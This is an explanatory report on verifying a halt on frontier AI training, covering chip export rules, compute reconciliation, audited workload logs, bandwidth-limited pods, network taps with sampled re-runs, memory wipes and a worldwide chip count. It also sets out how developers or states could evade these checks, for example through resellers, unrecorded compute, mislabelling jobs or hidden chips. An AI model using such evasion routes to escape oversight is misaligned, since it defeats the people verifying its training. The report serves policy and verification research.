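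The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide significant compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add up the compute of data centers they have linked to work as one. Operators that already provide more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

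Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. This amounts to a customer identification duty, and other rules contain similar ones. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that the buyer must vet its own customers, including those who only use the chips remotely. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) summarizes guidance from May, which confirms that the older license requirement depends on the parent company, wherever the subsidiary is located.

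Much of this would be useful for verifying a halt. A verifier would want to know a customer's ultimate parent and its total compute across linked sites. 760 H100s is about a fortieth of the number needed to complete the 10²⁶ run in 100 days. A government could treat Developer A as the rule now treats companies from embargoed countries.

None of these rules, however, requires anyone to report how much compute an American developer rents from an American cloud. They control exports, and renting a chip inside the United States isn't an export. Tan explains that the bureau has few tools for compute in US data centers, even when the customer is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would change that by treating remote access as an export. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026, after an earlier one stalled in the Senate.

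The adding-up rule also has a gap. It covers linked data centers, and eight unrelated providers that share a customer may not count as linked. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. To use that exemption, a provider must find out what its customer is running, which providers say they don't look at. The bureau may struggle to check their answers. Tan cites assessments by Congress's audit office that the physical chip trade had already stretched the bureau.

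The US government has authority over a data center abroad because of the American technology in its chips, so a foreign provider that uses only Chinese chips is largely outside that authority. For other foreign providers, the new rule adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if the supplier files reports, and those reports could give a verifier a record of deliveries to those five countries, but not to Norway.

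A simpler way to check the contracts that the developer has disclosed is for the halt to require it to give each provider written permission to hand over its records. A Norwegian provider would then have little reason to refuse, and no American inspector would have to claim authority in Norway. Consent won't help the verifier find contracts that the developer has hidden, so for those it would depend on tracing payments and chip deliveries, on the developer's staff, or on help from the Norwegian government.

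### A worked reconciliation

In this invented example, Developer A has stopped training and declares 350,000 H100-equivalents at three cloud providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The providers report their own figures, and the verifier collects records of chip deliveries to the data halls where A's work runs.

| Provider | A's declaration | Provider's declaration | Chips delivered to those halls |
|---|---|---|---|
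| Alder | 200,000 | 200,000 | 218,000 |
| Birch | 100,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Cedar | 50,000 | 38,000 | 58,000 |
| Total | 350,000 | 363,000 | 401,000 |

Birch's figure is 25,000 too high and Cedar's is 12,000 too low. These errors partly cancel, so the two sets of declarations differ by only 13,000 in total, or about 4 percent, which a hurried auditor might attribute to rounding.

Birch has the largest gap, which comes from a difference in units. Birch reported 125,000 physical chips, each of which does 80 percent of the work of an H100, while A reported the same chips as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Both declarations were honest, and the verifier only has to confirm the chip model from the delivery papers.

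A claims to use 12,000 more chips at Cedar than Cedar says it supplies to A. This is odd, because a developer that was cheating would be expected to claim fewer. The verifier asks A for its invoices, which show that A gets the missing 12,000 through a reseller that Cedar had listed as a separate customer. Cedar's contract with the reseller is for 20,000 chips, so somebody else is using the other 8,000. Those 20,000 and the 38,000 that Cedar supplies directly to A account for all 58,000 chips delivered.

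The reseller names a robotics start-up. The start-up's accounts show that it pays the rent with a loan from A, and the loan agreement gives A an option on any model the start-up trains. The verifier adds the 8,000 chips to A's list and asks what they have been running since the halt began.

Alder's row looked correct, and only the delivery records show 18,000 extra chips there. Power readings couldn't have confirmed the extra chips, because hot weather or a busy month might also explain a 9 percent difference. Alder explains that it owns the chips and uses them to sell A's existing model to its own customers. Neither company thought to mention them because A doesn't rent them. The arrangement breaks no rule, but the chips hold A's weights and so belong on the list. A real halt would raise the same question, because Anthropic offers Claude to customers of all three of the largest clouds.

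The corrected list has 376,000 H100-equivalents, 26,000 more than A declared. The start-up's 8,000 matter most, though at the ordinary speed they would need about a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the faster speed that a cautious verifier assumes, 12,000 chips could finish the same run in 100 days. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin that halves this number, so anything above 6,000 chips deserves an explanation.

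Six thousand chips is only 1.6 percent of this list. Billing and chip delivery records can plausibly be accurate to within that margin, but power contracts can't. The margin shrinks as the developer grows. For a company with two million H100-equivalents, the same 6,000 chips would be 0.3 percent.

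## Checking what known chips are being used for

The corrected list in the last example has 376,000 H100-equivalents, and the verifier has to find out whether any of them are training a forbidden model. It could have them all switched off, which takes almost no technology but would end A's business. Or it could record the data going in and out of each data center and re-run a random sample of the jobs. The check has to be more detailed when a halt lets the chips do more ordinary work.

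The check also has to convince whoever relies on it. A government that halts a company at home can demand its records and prosecute executives who lie, but it has no such power over a rival state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to cheat, while the inspecting government conspires with its own companies to steal model weights, code and training data.

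### Switching chips off

A chip without power can't train anything, so a power reading near zero needs little interpretation. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the finer tools for checking workloads aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, better tools would allow the data centers to turn back on.

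If the halt applied to one company under domestic law, a regulator could order cloud providers to close its accounts and confirm the closures in writing. The verifier would still need the names of the customers who rented the chips next. In a worldwide halt, a rival state would want the machines switched off, its own meters on the power supply, and some assurance that nobody could move the chips to another building.

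The drawback is that everyone who depends on the chips loses the service. A government might accept this for a few weeks at one company, particularly if customers can move to B or C, but under a worldwide halt customers would have no other provider to move to.

### Allowing only customer inference

The AI Futures Project's rule would require companies to use all their compute for outside customers, which would keep services for those customers running. The simplest way to check compliance is to compare the amount of computing customers paid for with the amount the chips could have done.

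That comparison is rough. Companies bill for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and reading a token takes much less chip time than writing one. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification start-up Lucid Computing, gives figures for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving a model with 6 trillion parameters. The rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens a second, or write about 100,000. The same number of billed tokens could therefore represent the work of one rack or of more than four. The verifier needs separate totals for tokens read and written, and the name of the model.

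It also has to know that the customers are independent of the company. Lifland notes that a customer's account could be used for AI research whose results go back to the company. The company could also use another developer's model for its own research. The second problem is worse under a single-developer halt, because A can buy access to B's newest model, which may soon be better than its own.

A domestic regulator can trace payments, read contracts and call the customers. A rival state would probably give customer records little weight and want evidence from the machines themselves, since a government that wanted to cheat could supply fake customers as well as fake records.

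### Audited workload logs

Companies also use chips for work that a halt might well permit, such as safety testing or watching for misuse. To allow this work, a verifier needs a record of every job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a scheme for keeping such records, called verified compute allocation disclosures. Dean and Larsen designed it to limit the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable, and a halt would be the extreme case in which that share is zero.

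First, the company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. The other details it records depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
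| Inference for the company itself | The account, the model, the tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the tokens, and links to the jobs it watches |

For the three kinds of inference, the log also keeps the transcript, unless the company has agreed to store nothing for that customer. Some ordinary business customers have such agreements, and for their conversations the auditor has token counts but no transcripts.

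Second, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it does anything to make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training better models and running inference to support any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or racks it hadn't yet started using.

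Third, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. In a made-up example of a company that isn't limiting its AI development, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 2 percent to customer conversations used for training. Serving customers takes 19 percent, safeguards against misuse and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent sits idle. The report also includes the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

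The report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute classed as harmless were really used for capabilities work, the sample would include some of that work about 96 percent of the time. It is less certain that a reader would recognise it from the company's description.

Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. The total hours in the log have to match the chips on the list. For A, each two-week log should account for about 126 million H100-equivalent hours, including idle time. The auditor can also follow the links between jobs, since an agent's record of launching an experiment should lead to an entry for that experiment. And the auditor can pull the code and data behind a job to check whether its label fits.

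Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under competitive pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram marks seven points of attack, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published figures. The last two worry them because neither requires an outright lie. A company can shift work to compute outside the scheme, or gradually broaden what it counts as harmless.

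Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. They base this figure on their own analysis of how the measures would withstand the attacks, not on a trial in which one team cheated and another tried to catch it. In the blog version, they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

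A 6 percent error would be tolerable for the limit they have in mind, which in one version caps capabilities research at 15 percent of compute. A company that reported 15 percent but used 21 would still have slowed down a lot. The same error is a much bigger problem for a halt. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, 6 percent of A's list is about 22,600 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 130 days at the ordinary chip speed and in under two months at the faster one. An audit this accurate could therefore confirm that A had stopped most of its research and still miss the run the halt was meant to prevent.

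Under domestic law, liability for false reports and detection by cloud providers can supply some of the missing accuracy. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through a channel that punishes false statements, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect that chief executives and boards who are liable for the numbers will start checking their own staff. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, studies developers who split or alter jobs to avoid regulation, and finds that cloud providers could probably detect this with the information they can realistically collect.

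A company's logs of its own activity would do little to reassure a rival state. Cankaya also expects that, for verification between states, totals such as the fraction of compute used for training would be too coarse to expose a covert project, and wants evidence about each job.

### Restricting traffic between groups of chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical without inspecting what the chips are running. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging updates, whereas customers mostly send and receive text, at about four bytes a token. A limit on how much data can pass between groups of chips could therefore cripple training while leaving ample room to serve customers.

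Lucid Computing's design divides a data center into "pods", each just big enough to serve a model of today's frontier size, and limits the bandwidth of each pod's connection to the outside. In its worked example, a pod is the rack of 72 chips described earlier. Lucid estimates the heaviest legitimate traffic, with many images, at 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and would set the limit at 125. If a new model were ten times the size of the current frontier, with 60 trillion parameters, a single full update at one byte per parameter would take more than five days to pass through that connection, and training needs a great many updates.

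Developers have invented training methods that exchange far less data, so the design adds two more obstacles. Each pod has roughly a sixtieth of the fast memory needed to train the larger model, which rules out methods that keep a full copy of the model in each pod. A router also sends every incoming request to a random pod, which makes it very inefficient to split the model across pods and pass partial results between them.

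Lucid estimates that all this would make the forbidden run take at least 350 times as much chip time, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Its reference run of about 10²⁷ FLOP would normally take 32,000 chips three months. At 350 times, it would take 11 million chips three months, or 32,000 chips nearly 90 years.

These are engineering estimates from an analysis that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has yet built the system or attacked it. The penalty also depends directly on the traffic limit, so a data center that persuaded the verifier to allow ten times the traffic would face a penalty of only 35. For a halt, the design's main weakness is that it targets new models larger than the current frontier. Lucid concedes that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models and for entirely new training methods, but most of the proposed limits on training would forbid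 some of those smaller models too. The design also doesn't establish whether A is still improving the model that crossed the trigger.

Using the pods would also be inconvenient, because they could only answer requests. Web searches and code execution would have to happen outside them. Fine-tuning and much interactive research would need other chips, which the verifier would have to check another way.

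A domestic regulator might let a cloud provider install the throttles and then inspect a few of them. A rival state would want to supply its own throttles. Lucid suggests putting two in series on the same cable, one made by each side, so that the stricter one always applies. Cameras and spot inspections would guard the equipment, and inspectors would open machines to look for undeclared wireless parts. This approach appeals to states because the verifier never needs to see model weights or anybody's conversations.

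### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

The most exact method is to keep evidence of every job and rerun some of the jobs. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, proposed an early version in which the AI chips themselves would occasionally save a copy of the weights they held in memory. The company would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that the training described in the transcript produced the saved weights. This required chips whose logging nobody could tamper with, and researchers regularly break secure hardware of that kind. It also required a practical way to prove that a transcript was genuine, which the proposal defined but didn't supply.

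Newer designs put the recorder on the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps, which copy passing traffic, on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would turn the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the data.

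In Cankaya's fuller system, the verifier receives only the signed hashes, and the data center's operator keeps the data. The hashes reveal none of the operator's secrets, but the operator can't later substitute data that makes its work look more innocent, because the hashes wouldn't match.

Later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator loads the data into a sealed set of machines with no outside connection. The machines run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. They output only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

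A match shows that a certain program could have produced the output, so the verifier must also confirm that the program was permitted. For inference, it can require the weights to match those of an approved model. It can also limit the size of each job, because answering a customer uses fixed weights and needs only a small input and a modest amount of computing, while a useful piece of a large training run generally needs far more.

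Sampling can work well even when the sample is tiny. If the verifier re-runs a share *s* of all jobs, each forbidden job has a probability of 1 − *s* of escaping. An evader with *k* forbidden jobs needs every one of them to escape, so:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

| Share of jobs re-run | 100 forbidden jobs | 1,000 forbidden jobs | 10,000 forbidden jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | Nearly 100% |
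| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one forbidden job once the number of forbidden jobs is about three divided by the share of jobs sampled. If the verifier samples one job in a thousand, that number is 3,000.

By Lucid's figures, the model in its example needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to read a token. If the rules limited each job to 10¹⁵ operations, or somewhat over a thousand tokens, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be split into 100 billion jobs. A verifier who re-ran one job in a billion would expect to pick about 100 of them, and would have almost no chance of missing them all.

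The arithmetic assumes that every job is in the pool, that the operator can't predict which ones the verifier will choose, and that the re-run always detects a forbidden job. If re-runs detect only half of the forbidden jobs, the effective share halves, which matters little in the example above. Missing jobs are a much bigger problem, because sampling can't find work that was never recorded. Cankaya therefore adds other defenses, including an accounting of each site's resources and the memory wipes described below.

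Cankaya takes another argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that wants to remain in an agreement while breaking it has to stay hidden every time, whereas someone who attacks a system openly can fail repeatedly. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. That loss might be a fine or prosecution for a company, or the end of the agreement for a state, which would leave its rivals free to train again.

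But a mismatch doesn't always mean cheating. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and the software that compares outputs can misjudge an unusual case. Even healthy chips can give slightly different answers to the same question, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Software can force a fixed order, but that slows the work. The AI company Thinking Machines says the slowdown is 5 percent in its own training runs.

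Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in 100,000 fails to match (an invented rate), every million jobs screened will produce ten false alarms. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors before relying on it. They would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, to determine whether a mismatch came from error or malice. Otherwise, a cheat can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment.

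Much of this machinery is unnecessary for a company under domestic law. A regulator could have an auditor with a confidentiality agreement re-run the sample on the company's own spare chips, while the cloud provider operated the taps. If the auditor found something odd, the regulator could question the engineers.

Rival states can't trust each other's electronics. Cankaya would treat any processor that the relying country didn't make as untrustworthy, even after an inspection. Several devices from different supply chains would therefore compute each hash and check one another's results. Guards or cameras would continuously watch who entered and what they touched, and sensors would monitor for data leaking out by radio or sound. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

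Zero-knowledge proofs may make some of this simpler. These are mathematical proofs that a computation followed the rules, and they reveal nothing else about it. Cankaya has since called the draft outdated because such proofs look closer to practical use than it assumed. They could replace the sealed machines, which would remove the worry that a secret might escape during a re-run. But they still take a great deal of computation. In an experiment with tiny models, proving that a model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Proving only a sample of tokens makes even that seem manageable, but each proof may have to cover all the text that came before the token, which could multiply the work by thousands for long conversations.

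### What engineers have tested

A small group of engineers is working on these tools, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Their work is at the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid has fitted out racks of H100 servers in a research cluster as a testbed. There, a government-funded red team tasked with breaking the tools controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. That arrangement should eventually give better evidence than any of the estimates so far.

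Amodo has also tested memory wiping. Training leaves new weights in a machine's memory. A verifier can destroy them by regularly clearing the memory and letting the operator reload only approved material, but it is hard to prove that the operator cleared everything. In Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. The machine can return them all only if it stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else.

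Wiping the memory proved awkward on a tray of H200s, partly because modern devices don't expose the details of their memory to the user. Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes. Readers of the results estimated that a full rack would take about 24 hours, with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut this to about 43 minutes, which is still a long interruption for a machine serving customers.

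Memory wipes need to be fast because slow ones can't be done often. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping memory every few minutes, which would erase new weights before an operator could finish copying them elsewhere. It also considers re-running outputs strictly enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic's capacity for hidden messages. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and inventing ways around them would take at least a year, unless AI were rapidly speeding up the research. That exception is a concern here because the halt is triggered by a model that can do AI research by itself.

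### Inference only, or training as well

Most of these tools check whether chips are doing anything other than inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes this from training verification, which would check that a training run stays within agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOP. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes developing inference-only verification first and verified training afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move almost all their chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect, and the monitoring technology might take one or two years to prepare.

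Lui objects to putting all or most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but accepts that it could support a coordinated global pause. Lui doesn't advocate going straight to training verification either, which is arguably harder.

A lawful training run would be harder to check than the use of a fixed model because training keeps changing the weights, so the verifier can't just compare them with an approved list. The verifier would have to follow the run from its starting weights through its code and data, and confirm that it stopped where the developer said it did.

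In return, training verification allows some training to continue. If the parties can verify only inference, training for small medical models and safety experiments that adjust weights must either stop or run on chips outside the system. The parties would also have trouble ending the halt gradually, because they couldn't check a promise to train only within certain limits.

For a single-developer halt, the gap is manageable. B and C are free to train, A's smaller permitted jobs can go through audited logs, and a regulator can ask questions. The *AI 2040* order makes more sense for the first months of a worldwide halt, when stopping large runs is urgent and the simplest rule is the easiest to check. That order may also slow research that depends on large experiments. Lifland warns that if a halt delays only the training runs, unused software improvements pile up and could cause a burst of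 progress when training resumes.

Exemptions to a halt would become harder to refuse as the months pass, and each would need a check that nobody has ready. Amodo lists "training is proceeding according to some agreed training code and data" among the claims that verification might eventually support. It has asked governments and companies which claims they need most, because some of the tools can verify only one claim.

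## Making the first worldwide count of AI chips

The verifier of a worldwide halt has to start with the chips, because there is no single company to start from. It needs a baseline inventory, which is a first full count of the AI chips that exist on an agreed date, with their owners and locations.

Later checks are only as good as this count. Suppose inspectors list a million chips in January and find the same million in the same racks in June. They know that no listed chip has moved, but a chip that sat in a warehouse in January and was never listed could go undetected for as long as it lasts, because nobody expects to find it anywhere.

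*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends the same order of work, locating the chips once and then monitoring them. It favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because several small data centers can train a model together and each may be hard to spot, whereas chips come from only a few companies.

### How many chips exist

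Nobody has counted the world's AI chips. The best public substitute comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, its researcher Josh You (2026) put the world stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the shares owned by Google and by Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent. The figures for xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave come from Epoch AI's notes on method. The table applies these shares to a stock of 20 million, and the last row is the remainder.

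| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | Roughly 3.3 million | Roughly 17% |

A verifier will have the most work to do on the last row, which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-sponsored projects, and firms such as Tesla. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this row.

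Most of these chips aren't used for frontier AI work. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the compute used by the five largest developers in December 2025 at a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, under a third of the world stock. The rest ran other work, such as advertising systems and other companies' cloud jobs. A worldwide verifier has to count those chips too, because their owners could train a model on them or rent them to someone who would.

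Nvidia made most of the stock. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If quarterly shipments kept growing at that rate from the 4.5 million of late 2025, chip makers would ship about 33 million more during 2026, and the stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, not a published count, but shipments of Google's chips roughly fit it. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which produces the chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal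 quarter of 2026.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This Chinese share is about twice the one in the table, a gap of roughly a million H100-equivalents on a stock of 20 million. One figure is based on ownership and the other on shipments, and smuggling may explain part of the gap.

All these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Those ranges apply to particular chips and quarters, and some of the errors presumably cancel in the total. But even a 10 percent error on 20 million is 2 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for about 69 forbidden runs at once, if each run uses 29,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A verifier can use public estimates to judge roughly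 what total to expect, but not as the baseline.

### From the factory to the rack

The count should begin at the factories because there are few of them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Three kinds of company hold production records. A designer such as Nvidia knows how many chips of each model it ordered and sold. A foundry such as TSMC, which manufactures chips to a designer's plans, knows how many silicon wafers it processed and how many working chips it got from each. Memory makers know how many stacks they shipped to each customer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If a chip model uses eight stacks and the memory makers supplied 8 million stacks for it, there should be about a million chips. A designer that reports 900,000 would need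 to explain the difference of about 100,000.

Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from outside. Its *AI Chip Components* works out how many wafers and memory stacks the known chip sales would have needed, and compares that with the total supply. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. An unknown chip maker would have had to use what was left, although even a few percent of the total supply could go into a lot of chips.

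The weakness in factory records is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A foundry that reports a 70 percent yield but achieves 75 percent could leave 5,000 working chips uncounted for every 100,000 it makes. Yields vary, and foundries treat them as trade secrets. Memory records help because manufacturers don't put expensive memory on processors that have failed their tests.

Nuclear inspectors have used old production records in a similar way. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn. It had been enriching uranium for years outside full inspection, so inspectors had to check that the list was complete as well as correct. They went through the enrichment plants' operating records. Enrichment divides uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and waste with less, so all the uranium-235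 that enters a plant should end up in one or the other. The first balances showed apparent gaps, which took months to work through.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA then examined the weapons programme, and by September it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. The accounting had worked even while South Africa was keeping the bombs secret, because a balance of nuclear material doesn't depend on what the material was made for.

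Chips are easier to count than uranium in one respect. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspector doesn't have to estimate how much material stuck to the pipes. But accounting for South Africa's uranium took about two years, even though the country had only a handful of plants, its government wanted to be believed, and the uranium hadn't passed through resellers, as some chips have.

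Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as Yam News (2026) noted in an article on Epoch AI's customs research, so Taiwanese export records cover most of them. Sales records then show the first buyer, which is often a company that assembles servers. In that case, the final owner appears only in the assembler's records.

Comparing the exporting and importing countries' customs records can expose a diversion. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 80,000 to 107,000 chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when two offices name different countries as the origin, so a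 gap like this gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove anything by itself.

Each owner then declares to its own government the address, model and serial number of every chip above the registration threshold. An owner may understate its holdings, so the verifier should look at the production and sales records first and keep its running total secret.

Physical counts come last because they cost the most. The owner of a declared site might have more chips there than it declared, and inspectors would have to walk every hall and count every rack to find them. Or it might have fewer, because some of the listed chips are really in use in a secret building. Inspectors can catch that by checking a random sample of the listed chips, using the same arithmetic as for re-running jobs. If 1 percent of the listed chips are absent, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of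 them.

An owner could also truck the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors can make this harder by reading serial numbers electronically from the chips instead of from labels, and by visiting several of an owner's sites on the same day. Afterward, they can rely on seals and location checks instead.

The count needs a fixed reference date. By the extrapolation above, chip makers now ship nearly 4 million H100-equivalents a month, so without a cut-off, new chips would arrive faster than inspectors could count them. Chips that leave the factory after the date would go straight onto the list and into monitored sites. The date also gives governments a reason to hide chips before the count starts, and because negotiations take months, they would have time to do it. Records from 2024 are valuable partly because hardly anyone was then thinking about hiding chips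 from a treaty.

Reconciliation combines these counts. In an invented example, the foundry, designer and memory makers agree that a million working chips of one model were made. The designer has 50,000 in its warehouse and server assemblers have 70,000. Inspectors confirm 845,000 at declared sites, and owners have returned 15,000 dead ones. That leaves 20,000 chips, or 2 percent, unaccounted for. If each does 2.3 times the work of an H100, they amount to 46,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for the 100-day run.

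The serial numbers show who first bought the missing 20,000 chips. If they went to 600 different customers, bad bookkeeping is the likely cause. If 17,000 of them passed through two resellers in the same month, the verifier can send its investigators to those resellers.

### Chips that the records lose

Smuggling is the largest known gap in the count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's range for the same two years is roughly 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its central estimate is that Chinese customers have bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute through official channels since 2022, so smugglers may have supplied more than Nvidia did.

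The world total includes these chips because Nvidia booked the sales, but they are not at the locations listed in the paperwork. Epoch AI thinks most of them went through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned earlier, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia.

It may be hard to get the owners of smuggled chips to declare them. Declaring a smuggled server gives investigators its serial number, which they can use to trace the supplier. Without some promise not to prosecute, both the buyer and the supplier would rather keep the server off the list. The US government would probably dislike making that promise, since it would reward people who broke its export controls, but a count that leaves out several hundred thousand chips in one country is a poor baseline.

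Chips in storage are another problem, because they use no power and send no data. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so this stockpile could supply 20 of the 100-day runs. Nvidia held another $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves unsold stock out of its headline figures and doesn't track servers during the weeks or months they spend between assembler and owner.

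A Huawei processor that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center never crosses a border, so there are no customs records to compare. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers and believes that in 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications. The amounts are small by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. It matters more to a verifier that China holds the production records. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese foundries, and China would presumably ask to send its own to TSMC and American chip designers.

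Inspectors must also record each chip's model. Yam News reported that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower models. An owner could hide computing power by declaring a fast chip as a slow one.

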